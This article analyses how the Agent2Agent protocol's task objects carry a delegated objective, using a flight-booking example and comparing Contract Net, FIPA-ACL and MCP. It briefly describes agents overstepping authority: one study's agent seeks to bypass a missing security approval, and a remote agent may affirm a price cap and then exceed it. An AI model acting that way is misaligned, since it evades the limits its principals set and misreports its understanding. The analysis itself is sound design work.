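# Task objects in agent-to-agent protocols and how well they carry goals and constraints

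## Delegating work between agents, and what an objective contains

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, keeping a record of what it has done, reading the results and choosing its next step. To arrange a trip, a company's assistant agent might look up a calendar, search a fare database and email the traveller. It may also delegate some of the work to a second agent, perhaps one that another company built and runs. The agent that delegates the work is called the client agent, and the one that receives the request and does the work is called the remote agent.

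A client agent usually delegates because the remote agent has a skill, data source or permission that it lacks. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), an agent can do a task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, give it to an outside agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. These options differ in cost and degree of confidence. The paper also distinguishes delegation from dividing a job into sub-tasks. Delegating a sub-task transfers responsibility and authority along with the work, so somebody has to answer for the outcome.

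Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which the party doing the delegated work may have interests of its own. A travel company's agent, for instance, could favour fares that earn the company a commission. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change as agents come to act for different people and firms. Delegation can also go wrong without a conflict of interest. An experienced person may overestimate what a less experienced colleague knows, and so ask for too little and too vaguely. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar mistakes between agents.

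The handoff is everything the client agent sends so that the remote agent can do the work. It can consist of free text, typed fields or, often, both. Free text is ordinary language, such as "keep it around two thousand euros if you can", which only a person or a language model can interpret. A typed field is a named slot that accepts only the kind of value the format's designers chose in advance, so ordinary software can check it. A maximum-price field that accepts only a number will reject "around two thousand". An arrival-time field can require a year and a time zone, which people tend to leave out when they write a sentence. The price field also has no room for "if you can", which may be an important qualification.

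### The Agent2Agent protocol

Developers need to agree on a format for agents from different makers to hand work to each other. Without one, they had to write custom integration code for every new pairing, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) on 9 April 2025 as a common format for these exchanges. It complements the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting an agent to tools and data.

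*Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, the launch post by Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025), gives the client agent the job of "formulating and communicating tasks" and the remote agent the job of acting on them. The two agents track the work through a task object, a structured record with an identifier, a state, a history and outputs. The first of the post's five design principles is that agents should collaborate in their "natural, unstructured modalities", even when they share no memory, tools or context. The original design therefore included free text, with structure around it for tracking the work.

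In *A2A v1.0*, a builder's guide to the current version of the protocol, Ghumare (2026) has a client agent send the request "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". The goal (the route) and the constraint (no tolls) are in a single piece of text. Ghumare also stresses that A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client agent cannot see its tools, memory, model or internal plan. If the remote agent misreads "avoid tolls", the client agent cannot see the reasoning in which the mistake occurred.

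A2A's Agent Card, the file in which a remote agent's operator advertises what the agent can do, combines fields for software with natural language for a model to read. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in the version 1.0 card, eight of them required. The fields for software include the card's version and its list of supported connections, while the natural language includes the descriptions of the agent and its skills. A program can check that the agent's description is present and is a string of characters, but this doesn't establish that the description is true. Neither does a valid cryptographic signature, which shows who published the card.

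Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects, in June 2025. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow formed the project with Google (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, was released on 12 March 2026. On 17 August 2026, Axios reported A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). By November, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, according to Rijo (2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*).

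### Support and use

Counts of A2A's supporters and measurements of its public use give very different impressions. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reported over 100 technology companies. Neither announcement explains what an organisation must do to count as a supporter, so the totals reflect goodwill at least as much as use.

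A2A does have real deployments, though. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers in the same way, so that users can start messages or calls through them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support A2A on their cloud platforms. On a smaller scale, the data company Eon put three specialist agents behind A2A when it had to move them out of its main assistant. Eon's engineers write in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that they would choose A2A again, though they found that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking.

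A2A is rare on the open web. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains for Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) checked 22,341 web hosts belonging to companies that offer programming interfaces, where cards should be most common, and found 65 providers with a card. Lane also reports that only 10 of the 65 cards conform fully to version 1.0, but this figure is less reliable because Lane counted the field `supportedInterfaces` as an error, whereas both Ghumare and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list it as part of the version 1.0 card. In *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, the developer Marc Dougherty (2026) writes from practice that A2A "continues to have low usage" although many frameworks support it, and that most advanced multi-agent work still runs on a single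 machine.

These probes find only cards at the standard public addresses, but a client agent can also get a card from a private registry or from its own configuration, so the probes would probably miss Eon's specialists and the agents inside a phone. The public count can also be too high, since Lane found that several providers use the card to advertise an MCP server and may not exchange A2A tasks at all. Most plausibly, A2A currently connects mainly parties that already know each other, and an open market in which agents hire strangers barely exists. This matters for the handoff because partners can agree on extra fields in advance, while strangers have only what the core protocol provides.

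### The parts of an objective

For example, a client agent might delegate a flight booking to a software travel agent. The request is to book four people from Berlin to Helsinki, arriving by 18:00 on 11 March, on refundable fares that total at most €2,400. Finance must approve the booking before payment. The four are travelling because they must attend a hearing at 09:00 the next day.

Only the first few words of this request state the goal. The objective is everything the client agent wants, including the conditions, the reasons and the limits on what the travel agent may do.

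| Part of the objective | What it is | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the client agent wants | Four people have seats from Berlin to Helsinki |
| Constraints | Conditions that any acceptable way of reaching the goal must satisfy | Arrival by 18:00 on 11 March; at most €2,400 in total; refundable fares |
| Success criteria | Tests by which the client agent decides whether to accept the result | Implied only: four valid tickets whose times, price and fare rules match the constraints, and an approval dated before the payment |
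| Priorities | What matters more when not everything is possible, or when several options are acceptable | Unstated |
| Purpose | The reason for wanting the goal | The hearing at 09:00 on 12 March |
| Limits of authority | What the remote agent may do by itself, and what needs someone else's permission | The travel agent may search for flights; it may not pay until finance approves |

The finance approval is a constraint in a loose sense, but it restricts how the travel agent acts, whereas the price cap restricts what it books. Anyone can check the price, arrival time and fare type on the finished booking, but tickets that meet every requirement may still have been bought with a payment that nobody authorised. Tomašev and colleagues argue for stricter controls wherever an action is hard to undo, such as a financial trade or an outgoing e-mail. Payment is the hard-to-undo step in the booking.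 Refundable fares reduce the risk, since the company could get its money back, but the approval is still necessary.

Success criteria are easy to forget because they overlap with constraints. For the constraint "refundable", the matching criterion has to specify what counts as sufficient evidence, such as the airline's fare rules or just the word "flexible" in a confirmation message. Tomašev and colleagues treat how much work it takes to check a result, and how subjective success is, as basic properties of any delegated task. The Helsinki booking is easy to check, and its success is largely objective. If the client agent had asked for "a comfortable journey", the two agents could disagree about the result without either having made a mistake.

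The request contains no priorities. If the cheapest refundable seats that arrive in time cost €2,520, the travel agent cannot satisfy every constraint, and the request does not specify whether to relax the budget, the deadline or the fare type. Because these are constraints, the travel agent should ask before relaxing any of them. Priorities also matter when more than one option satisfies every constraint. A direct flight at €2,350 and a connection at €1,900 may both be acceptable, but the client agent has not said which it prefers.

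Knowing the purpose of a task indirectly helps an agent judge alternatives. If the airline cancels the chosen flight, a replacement that lands at 21:00 on 11 March breaks the deadline but still gets everyone to the hearing, while one that lands at 10:00 on 12 March is too late. A travel agent that knows about the hearing can ask a much more useful question, proposing the first flight and ignoring the second. It still has to ask before booking, because the 18:00 limit may have a reason of its own, such as a meeting with a lawyer that evening.

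### Faithful carriage

A handoff carries an objective faithfully when the receiving agent can recover each part of the objective and follows every part in its work.

The first condition fails when something drops out or changes on the way. If the words "in total" disappear from the booking request, the travel agent may read €2,400 as a price per person and spend up to €9,600. If "refundable" disappears, it will probably buy the cheapest tickets. Such losses can happen without an attacker. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites several studies from 2026 in which constraints went missing while agents were dividing up work.

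The second condition is needed because information can survive a handoff but stop directing action. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic availability" to mean that the information is still there and "operational preservation" to mean that it still directs action. In the paper's opening example, a reviewing agent notices that sending a vendor summary outside the company requires a security approval, which is missing. The handoff to the next agent mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

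Sun and colleagues break a requirement of this kind into four elements: the action it blocks, the condition that would lift the block, the party able to satisfy that condition, and an acceptable alternative in the meantime. For the flight booking, these would be paying, approval, the finance department, and perhaps holding the seats while finance decides. A note that "finance approval is in progress" mentions the approval but omits the ban on paying.

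Each part of an objective governs the work differently. A constraint removes options, and a limit of authority stops an action until somebody gives permission. Success criteria determine when the work is done. Priorities and purpose shape choices among the remaining options. Because they rarely forbid anything, a remote agent can neglect them without any visible breach.

A good result is weak evidence of a faithful handoff. The travel agent might buy refundable tickets because they were the cheapest that day, even though its instructions no longer included that requirement. Sun and colleagues found that a separate authorisation check prevented nearly all forbidden actions while the handoffs themselves remained damaged. The task can also fail after a faithful handoff, for instance if every flight to Helsinki is full.

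A format also cannot secure the second condition alone. A typed field for the finance approval lets the travel company's software block the payment until the approval arrives, but only if the company has connected that field to its payment system. The client agent cannot check that connection from outside the company.

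## What an A2A task records and where the objective sits

The task object in A2A version 1.0 has six fields, none reserved for a goal, constraint, deadline, budget or success criterion. The objective of the Helsinki booking is in a message instead. The task object contains it only if the travel agent keeps that message there, which the protocol does not guarantee.

### The six fields

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the fields as follows.

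| Field | Required | What it holds | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `id` | Yes | An identifier that the remote agent's server generates | `task-81` |
| `contextId` | No | An identifier that groups related tasks and messages | The conversation about the Helsinki trip |
| `status` | Yes | A state from a fixed list, with an optional message and time | "Working", with the time of the last update |
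| `artifacts` | No | The outputs of the task | The tickets, once they exist |
| `history` | No | Messages that the agents exchanged during the task | Possibly the booking request |
| `metadata` | No | Named values of any kind | Whatever the travel agent's developers put there |

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers on Google's platform, lists the same six fields. So does pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), which documents the A2A project's own library for the Go programming language.

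Releases after 1.0 have probably not changed this. Under the specification's versioning rules, a patch release such as 1.0.1 does not affect compatibility, so it is unlikely to add a goal field. Version 1.1, the release candidate, could add one. The Linux Foundation's roadmap, published in April, covers an interoperability specification, registries, testing tools and security practices, but does not mention goals or constraints.

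Because only `id` and `status` are required, a task can be valid without describing the work. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for a detailed report on climate change and first receives a task containing only an identifier and the state "working", which could equally represent a flight booking.

The `status` field is the most tightly typed. Its state must be one of nine values, and its timestamp must be in UTC. The timestamp shows when the remote agent recorded the status, but no field shows when the work is due. A client agent can list its tasks by context, state or time of last update, but not by deadline or remaining budget.

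A remote agent may use the `contextId` to look up earlier conversation, so the ID can affect a new task's objective without containing any of it. Suppose the client agent told the travel agent in January that the company buys only refundable fares, then left this out of the Helsinki request. If both exchanges share a context, the travel agent may still apply the rule. But the specification also lets agents discard old contexts. If the travel agent has discarded the January conversation, the rule is lost, even though the task object looks the same.

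That leaves `metadata`, which could hold an entry such as `"maxPrice": 2400`. The core protocol doesn't define `maxPrice`, so the entry is useful only to agents whose developers have agreed on its meaning beforehand. Developers can define that meaning in an extension, which is a published addition to A2A with its own identifier.

The client agent also cannot write the entry into the task itself. A2A's operations let a client send messages, read and list tasks, cancel them and subscribe to updates, but not edit a task object. A client can attach metadata to its request, to a message or to part of a message, but the remote agent's software determines whether any of it reaches the task. The task object is therefore the remote agent's record of the work, which the client agent can read.

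### The booking on the wire

The client agent starts the booking by calling the `SendMessage` operation. The request below is in JSON, a text format for structured data, and omits technical headers such as the protocol version.

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "Book four people from Berlin to Helsinki, arriving by 18:00 on 11 March. Refundable fares, at most €2,400 in total. Do not pay until finance has approved. They have a hearing at 09:00 on 12 March."
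    }]
  },
  "configuration": {
    "acceptedOutputModes": ["application/pdf"],
    "returnImmediately": true
  }
}
```

The whole objective is in the `text` value. The protocol treats this value as a string, so software that validates the request will accept any other string in its place. The text is also ambiguous, because "18:00" could mean Berlin time or Helsinki time, which is an hour ahead. A typed time value could have removed this ambiguity. A2A requires UTC for its own timestamps, but not for times that a client agent writes in a sentence.

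A message consists of one or more parts, and each part holds text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The client agent could send its price limit as structured data, such as `{"maxPrice": 2400, "currency": "EUR"}`, which names the constraint and separates it from the rest of the request. But the specification allows any JSON value in such a part, so `"maxPrice": "cheap"` is equally valid. Only a prior agreement between the two agents can establish that `maxPrice` must be a number.

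The request contains no task identifier, because a client agent cannot choose one for a new task. The remote agent may create a task or reply with a plain message, and the client agent has no setting to require a task. Ghumare warns developers that their software must treat a plain message as a complete answer, since a server may skip the task for a request that takes little work. A flight booking takes time and needs an approval, so a sensible travel agent would create a task for it. But it might first reply with a question about luggage, before any task object exists.

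If the travel agent does create a task, its response could look like this:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-81",
    "contextId": "ctx-19",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING",
      "timestamp": "2027-03-02T09:14:00.000Z"
    }
  }
}
```

This response contains nothing about Helsinki, the price or the finance department. The client agent learns that the travel agent has accepted some work and started on it, but not how the travel agent has understood that work. The travel agent could add a useful status message, such as "searching for refundable fares under €2,400 in total", but the message is optional and its content is again free text.

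The response arrives immediately because the client agent set `returnImmediately` to true. By default, `SendMessage` waits until the task has ended or the remote agent needs input or authentication. Ghumare considers this default the most likely cause of timeouts in calls to an agent, and a search for four refundable seats could easily take long enough to time out. If the client agent resends the request after a timeout, the specification allows but does not require the travel agent to recognise the duplicate by its `messageId`, so the travel agent could begin a second booking for the same four people.

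The specification's own flight-booking example shows both the strength and the fragility of this arrangement. A client sends only "Book me a flight". The remote agent creates a task, marks it as needing input and asks where the traveller wants to fly from and to. The client replies "From San Francisco to New York" and includes the task's identifier. A strict booking form would have rejected the first message, but here the agents filled in the missing details in one exchange.

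After that exchange, however, neither of the client's messages contains the whole goal, because one lacks the route and the other doesn't mention a flight. A reader must combine them to learn what the task is for, but the task that the remote agent returns in the example includes neither message.

### When the request is missing from the task

The `history` field is the obvious place for the request, but the specification lets the remote agent decide which messages to keep there. The agent may omit passing remarks and any messages exchanged before the task was created. Clients must not rely on the history to contain important messages unless the two sides have separately agreed that it will. The task object may therefore not include the request that led the remote agent to create it.

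The gap before the task exists matters most for agents that discuss a job before accepting it. *Life of a Task*, a page of A2A documentation, describes "hybrid" agents, which negotiate the scope of a task in messages and then create a task to track its execution. In the booking, the travel agent might ask whether €2,400 covers luggage, and the client agent might answer that it does. That answer changes the constraint and rules out a €2,350 fare with €120 of luggage fees. If the travel agent creates the task only after this exchange, the specification does not require it to keep any of those messages.

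Even when the history is complete, the client agent may not receive the beginning of it. The client can limit how many messages it gets back, and the server may apply a lower limit. Both limits keep the most recent messages. In a task with one request and two rounds of questions and answers, a limit of four messages returns the discussion without the request.

A2A is much stricter about outputs. The specification advises agents not to deliver results in messages and gives results their own field, `artifacts`, to separate data from conversation. It also warns clients not to rely on messages to deliver critical information. This warning follows a passage about clients that disconnect and miss status updates, so it probably refers to the remote agent's messages. Delivery of the client agent's request is more secure, because the client agent normally gets a reply or an error. But the objective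 is also critical information, and A2A has no field like `artifacts` to hold it once it has arrived.

How often requests go missing in practice depends on the software. The Go library on pkg.go.dev includes a helper function that creates a task from the client's first message, and in the library's example the new task has one message in its history. Developers who use this helper keep the opening request automatically. A Rust library documented on docs.rs adds an `input` field to the task object to hold the message that created the task. The core protocol has no such field, and the specification advises software to ignore fields it does not recognise, so a client agent built with different software will probably not read it. The addition suggests that one developer found the core object incomplete.

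The travel agent may still have the request when the task object omits it. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a Python library for building A2A agents, keeps tasks in one store, in A2A's format, with their status, artifacts and message history. It keeps the conversation in another store, in whatever form suits the agent. The language model may work from the second store, so the task object can omit a constraint that the agent is following, or include one that is no longer in the material the model reads. In either case, a client agent that inspects the task object does not see the material that directs the work.

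The client agent should keep a copy of its own request. The omission still causes trouble when somebody else needs to read the task, or when the client agent loses its copy. Ghumare points out that before version 1.0, a client that lost its task identifiers lost the work, and that the new `ListTasks` operation solves this by returning the tasks a client is allowed to see. For the flight booking, the recovered list might contain three tasks in the state "working". Without their histories, the client agent would have to guess from contexts and timestamps which one is the Helsinki trip. A finance officer who wanted to check the booking against the original request would also lack the history, and would have to trust the client agent's copy.

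### What the request does type

The `configuration` in a `SendMessage` request does contain typed fields, all of them about how the remote agent should reply.

| Setting | What the client agent can specify | Use in the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| `acceptedOutputModes` | File and data formats that it can accept | Tickets as PDF files |
| `taskPushNotificationConfig` | Where and how to send updates | A notice to the client agent when the state changes |
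| `historyLength` | The maximum number of past messages to return | The last ten messages |
| `returnImmediately` | Whether to reply before the work is finished | Yes, because the search may take a while |

Of these, the list of accepted formats comes closest to being part of the objective, because it sets a condition on the result that software can test. But the specification says only that agents "should" follow the list, which in its terminology is a recommendation. A travel agent that returns the tickets as a web page instead of the requested PDF has therefore not violated the specification.

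The rest of the request adds little. One optional field routes it to the right agent when several share an address, and headers give the protocol version and any extensions. A message can also list the identifiers of earlier tasks as background, such as last year's Helsinki booking. The list does not indicate which features of that booking the travel agent should repeat.

A2A has no typed field for five of the six parts of an objective set out earlier: the goal, success criteria, priorities, purpose and limits of authority. The sixth part, constraints, has a typed field only for the output format. The price cap, the arrival time, the requirement for refundable fares and the ban on paying before finance approves have no typed fields.

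This determines which mistakes software can catch. In one example in the specification, a client asks for 150 tasks per page, and the server rejects the request and returns an error giving the allowed range, 1 to 100. If the travel agent books tickets for €3,000, there is no equivalent error because the protocol has no number to compare the price with. The booking can reach the "completed" state with every message being valid A2A.

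A client that needs the answer in a particular structure also has to specify that structure outside the typed fields. In another of the specification's examples, a client requests a list of its open IT tickets and uses the metadata of its text part to specify that each item should have a ticket number and a description. The remote agent returns the list in that structure, but as text containing JSON, which the client has to convert. The example works because the remote agent can interpret a metadata entry that the core protocol does not define.

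The travel agent has a similar difficulty telling the client agent what it needs. Its Agent Card can describe a booking skill with a name, a description, tags, example requests and accepted formats, but none of these is a typed list of required details, such as dates, number of travellers and maximum price. Ghumare counts the lack of defined meanings for skills among A2A's gaps, mainly because it makes choosing an agent harder. It also makes writing a complete request harder, because the client agent has to infer from a description what the travel agent will need to know. If the request leaves something out, the travel agent can ask for it, as in the specification's flight example, but only if it realises the detail is missing. It is less likely to ask about the finance approval, since nothing about a flight search would suggest to an outside company that such a rule exists.

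### Why the core leaves the objective untyped

One of the specification's guiding principles is "opaque execution", so the client agent cannot look inside the remote agent. A company can offer an agent without revealing how it works, and can replace its model or internal design without breaking customers' software. Another principle is that A2A should support many kinds of content, so the same task object has to handle requests about the weather, an image edit, a quarterly sales report and a flight.

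Opacity is a good reason to leave out fields for the remote agent's plan or tool calls, but not the objective, which comes from the client agent and which the remote agent has to know anyway. If anything, opacity makes a record of the objective more valuable. A client agent that could watch the travel agent search for fares would notice a missing filter for refundable tickets. Since it can't watch, it depends on what the travel agent reports. A statement of the request as the travel agent received it would be one of the few things the client agent could check before any money is spent.

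The variety of tasks is a better reason to leave fields for goals and constraints out of the core protocol. Even fields that sound universal can be ambiguous. A `deadline` of 18:00 on 11 March could be when the travellers must land or when the travel agent must finish booking, and an agent that assumed the second could book too late for them to arrive on time. A `budget` of €2,400 could limit the price of the tickets or the agent's own fee. Such fields would need definitions precise enough for strangers to interpret them the same way, and those definitions would differ between flights and image editing. It's reasonable to leave this work to people who know each industry, and to let the core protocol carry whatever they agree on.

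New core fields also take a lot of work to introduce. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 broke the existing software for reading A2A messages, and the project now maintains libraries in six programming languages. The JavaScript library reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification. An optional field would be less disruptive, but agents with older libraries would ignore it, and a client agent might wrongly assume that they had read it. Demand for a goal field may also be limited. Ghumare's list of what A2A lacks includes a standard registry, a defined format for serving several customers and payment settlement, but not a goal field, and developers used to instructing language models in prose may not see a need for one.

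These arguments justify leaving typed goals and constraints out of the core, but they are much weaker reasons for guaranteeing so little about the history. Keeping the client agent's request with the task would need no shared vocabulary and would reveal nothing about the remote agent's internal workings. The remote agent would only have to store the messages it had received, including those from before the task existed. Storage costs money, and some requests contain personal data that a company will want to delete, so a rule would need exceptions and time limits. But the Go library already keeps the first message when developers use its helper. At present, only partners who have made their own arrangement can be sure that the task contains the request. Requiring something similar to the Go helper's behavior would let a client agent rely on this even if it had never dealt with the travel agent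 before.

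## Protocols and proposals that give goals and limits their own fields

Designers have been giving parts of an objective their own fields since 1980. Their designs differ in which parts get a field and in who checks the value, and who checks it matters at least as much. If only the travel agent reads the €2,400 price cap, it could misread the request and overspend, which a payment system that enforces the cap would prevent.

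### Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers on a network can share work by bidding. A computer with a task to delegate, called the manager, announces the task to the others. Idle computers bid for it, and the manager awards a contract to the bidder it rates most suitable. The contractor may then split the task and become the manager of the pieces. Smith tested the protocol in a simulation called CNET, where one application was a sensor network that mapped vehicle traffic.

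A task announcement has four slots for information about the task.

| Slot | What it holds | In Smith's sensor example | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task abstraction | A brief description of the task | The task type "signal" and the manager's position | Flight booking, Berlin to Helsinki |
| Eligibility specification | Criteria that a bidder must meet | Has a sensor and is in area A | Can issue airline tickets |
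| Bid specification | The information that each bid should contain | The bidder's position, and the name and type of each sensor | Total price, arrival time and fare type |
| Expiration time | The deadline for bids | 17:30 UTC on 28 February 1979 | Noon on 3 March |

None of the slots holds a constraint on the result. The eligibility specification restricts who may bid, and the expiration time closes the bidding without setting a date for the work. A manager with a €2,400 cap would instead ask every bidder for a total price and reject any bid above the cap. The manager doesn't send the cap to the bidders, and applies it before any work starts. This works well for anything a bidder can state in advance, such as the price or arrival time, but it doesn't help with the finance approval, which restricts what the contractor may do after winning the contract.

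The award message has another slot, the task specification, for the data the contractor needs to begin. In the sensor example it lists the two sensors to use, and in the booking example it could hold the ban on paying. But Smith left the contents of every slot to the people applying the protocol, and acknowledged that this was the difficult part. CNET gave them a simple language of objects, attributes and values, with a few general terms such as TASK and TYPE, but they had to add terms like SENSOR themselves.

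Each computer checks its own eligibility, and the manager ranks the bids. When a final report arrives, CNET by default stores it as the outcome of the contract without checking the result. The manager can test the result only with a custom procedure for that type of task.

Smith also considered giving each task a numerical priority to help contractors choose between announcements, but decided that a number was not enough in general. All the computers would have to use the same criteria for importance, and importance would have to fit on a single scale. Similarly, a single priority number for the Helsinki trip couldn't express how much extra the company would pay for a direct flight.

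In *COALESCE*, a framework for outsourcing work between language-model agents, Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) consider Contract Net's basic form too limited in how managers can express preferences and too simple in handling failure. They add that the skills of language-model agents are often qualitative and their performance uncertain, which makes bids harder to compare. Being good at finding cheap fares, for example, is a matter of degree, unlike having a sensor. Contract Net does handle refusals well, because an agent that is awarded a contract directly, without bidding, can refuse it and give its reasons in a dedicated slot.

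### KQML and FIPA-ACL

The agent languages of the 1990s labelled each message with the act it performs, such as asking, telling or requesting. In the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), each message type, or performative, expresses an attitude towards the message's content (Labrou and Finin, 1997, *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification*). The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards association, developed a similar language, FIPA-ACL. Its message standard (FIPA, 2002) has 13 parameters, of which only the performative is mandatory.

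In FIPA's style, the flight booking could look like this:

```
(request
  :sender    client-agent
  :receiver  travel-agent
  :content   "(book (from BER) (to HEL) (seats 4)
               (max-total-eur 2400) (refundable true))"
  :language  booking-language
  :ontology  business-travel
  :reply-by  20270302T170000Z)
```

The performative marks the message as a request rather than, for example, a report that the seats have been booked. The `language` parameter names the formal language of the content so that the receiving software can parse it. The `ontology` parameter names a shared vocabulary that defines the terms. A good business-travel ontology would specify that `max-total-eur` covers all four passengers and whether it includes luggage. In A2A, an extension has to define these meanings.

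FIPA also lets an agent that can't process a parameter or its value reply with a standard `not-understood` message, whereas under the A2A specification, software should ignore fields it does not recognise. FIPA's approach is much safer for constraints, because the client agent can learn before any purchase that part of its request had no effect. The reply is optional, though, so a client that doesn't receive one can't assume that the receiver understood everything.

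FIPA-ACL still has no separate parameters for goals, constraints or success criteria, so they all go in `content`, which the standard leaves to the receiver to interpret. Even `reply-by` is only the latest time the sender would like an answer, and FIPA warns readers not to confuse it with the end of the whole exchange. Senders can name a vocabulary for the content, but the standard does not provide one.

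That work was a major reason these languages did not spread. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, says the older languages had rich definitions of meaning but depended on handcrafted ontologies and were often too rigid for open-ended use. Booking a flight, for example, would have required both companies to support the same travel vocabulary. Language models let developers skip this step, because a model can interpret a request that nobody has formalised.

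According to the survey, the added flexibility has a drawback. Most current protocols have increasingly mature ways to deliver messages and define their structure, but offer little support for clarifying a request, aligning context or verifying that both sides mean the same thing. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask which Springfield, but a protocol can deliver the request without either agent noticing the ambiguity. A2A's state for requesting input helps only if the remote agent spots the problem. A field that accepted only airport codes would have forced the client agent to choose an airport.

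### Meanings that an outsider can check

A standard performative is useful only if agents use it in the same way, so FIPA tried to define each one precisely. An early definition of a request, from FIPA (2000), uses formal logic:

```
<i, request(j, a)>
  FP:  FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
  RE:  Done(a)
```

Here agent *i* asks agent *j* to perform action *a*. `B_i` means that *i* believes something, and `I_j` means that *j* intends something. FP stands for the preconditions of sending the request. The sender must believe that *j* is the agent to perform the action, and must not already believe that *j* intends to get it done. The first term adds any preconditions of the action that concern the sender's mental attitudes. RE stands for the effect the sender wants, which is that the action has been done.

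If the client agent asks for four seats although it believes that the travel agent already intends to book them, it has misused `request` by this definition. But the message is identical to a proper one, so neither the travel agent nor an auditor can detect the misuse.

Singh (1999) made this a general objection in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. Most applications involve independent agents built by different people in different ways, and there is no uniform method for determining what such agents believe or intend, so a standard that rests on beliefs and intentions can't be enforced. The objection applies at least as strongly to language models. A client agent can ask the travel agent whether it understood the price cap, but the travel agent may say yes and then exceed the cap.

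The alternative is to define messages by the commitments they create. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu et al., 2026) summarises this approach as relying on publicly observable facts, such as whether an agent has made, passed on or fulfilled a commitment. If the travel agent accepts the Helsinki request, it commits to delivering four refundable tickets that meet the deadline and the price cap. Anyone with the message log and the tickets can check whether it kept that commitment, without knowing how the travel agent works inside.

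This fits A2A's principle of opaque execution well, but A2A does not define such commitments. Its "working" state indicates that the travel agent has begun, but does not specify what it has committed to do. Commitments must also be precise enough to judge, so "a reasonable price" is a poor basis for one, and a breach may be discovered only after the money has been spent. They make an agent accountable for its conduct but do not establish that it understood the request.

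### Tool calls and tasks in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) starts from a typed request. An agent calls a tool by name and supplies arguments, whose names and types the tool's schema sets out. If a travel company offered a booking tool, the call could look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_flights",
    "arguments": {
      "from": "BER",
      "to": "HEL",
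      "passengers": 4,
      "arriveBy": "2027-03-11T18:00:00+02:00",
      "maxTotalEur": 2400,
      "refundableOnly": true
    }
  }
}
```

The tool's name gives the goal, and most of the constraints have become values that software can check. The time includes a UTC offset, so it can only mean 18:00 in Helsinki. If the client agent entered "cheap" as the maximum price, a check against the schema would catch the error before the search began.

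A tool call normally makes the caller wait for the result, which is impractical for long jobs. MCP therefore introduced tasks as an experimental feature in November 2025 and moved them to a separate extension in its specification of 28 July 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension*. The official overview, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, explains that the server decides for each request whether to return the result or a task. If it returns a task, the client uses the task's identifier to check progress and collect the result.

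The MCP task itself contains no more of the objective than an A2A task does, and MCP's advantage comes entirely from the tool call that created the task. The extension's draft specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, gives the task an identifier, one of five states, an optional status message, two timestamps, a suggested interval between progress checks and a retention period. The retention period determines when the server may discard the task, and is not a deadline the client can set for the work.

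An MCP server can also use typed fields to ask questions during the work. It sends a form with its own schema, and the client returns the answer under the same key. In the draft specification's example, the form has one required text field, for the user's name. A travel tool could use a form to ask whether finance has approved the payment and accept only yes or no. An A2A agent would usually ask the same question in a message, to which "finance is looking at it" would also be a valid reply.

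Typed arguments are limited because the tool's author chooses them. If `book_flights` has no argument for an approval, the client agent must omit the condition or put it in a general `notes` field, where it becomes free text again. A better-designed service would offer separate tools for searching, holding seats and paying. The client agent could then apply the finance rule itself, without sending it to the service, by calling the payment tool only after the approval arrived. As with a price cap in Contract Net, enforcing the constraint would not depend on the other party.

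A tool call also loses most of its advantage when the tool is an agent. Predoaia and colleagues built a four-agent system that turns a written description into a software model, once with MCP and once with A2A. In the MCP version, each agent was a server with a single tool. The user's description went to the first agent's tool as a prompt, and that agent passed the prompt to the next as an argument. Checking such a prompt against a schema can confirm that it is text, but not whether a requirement is missing from it.

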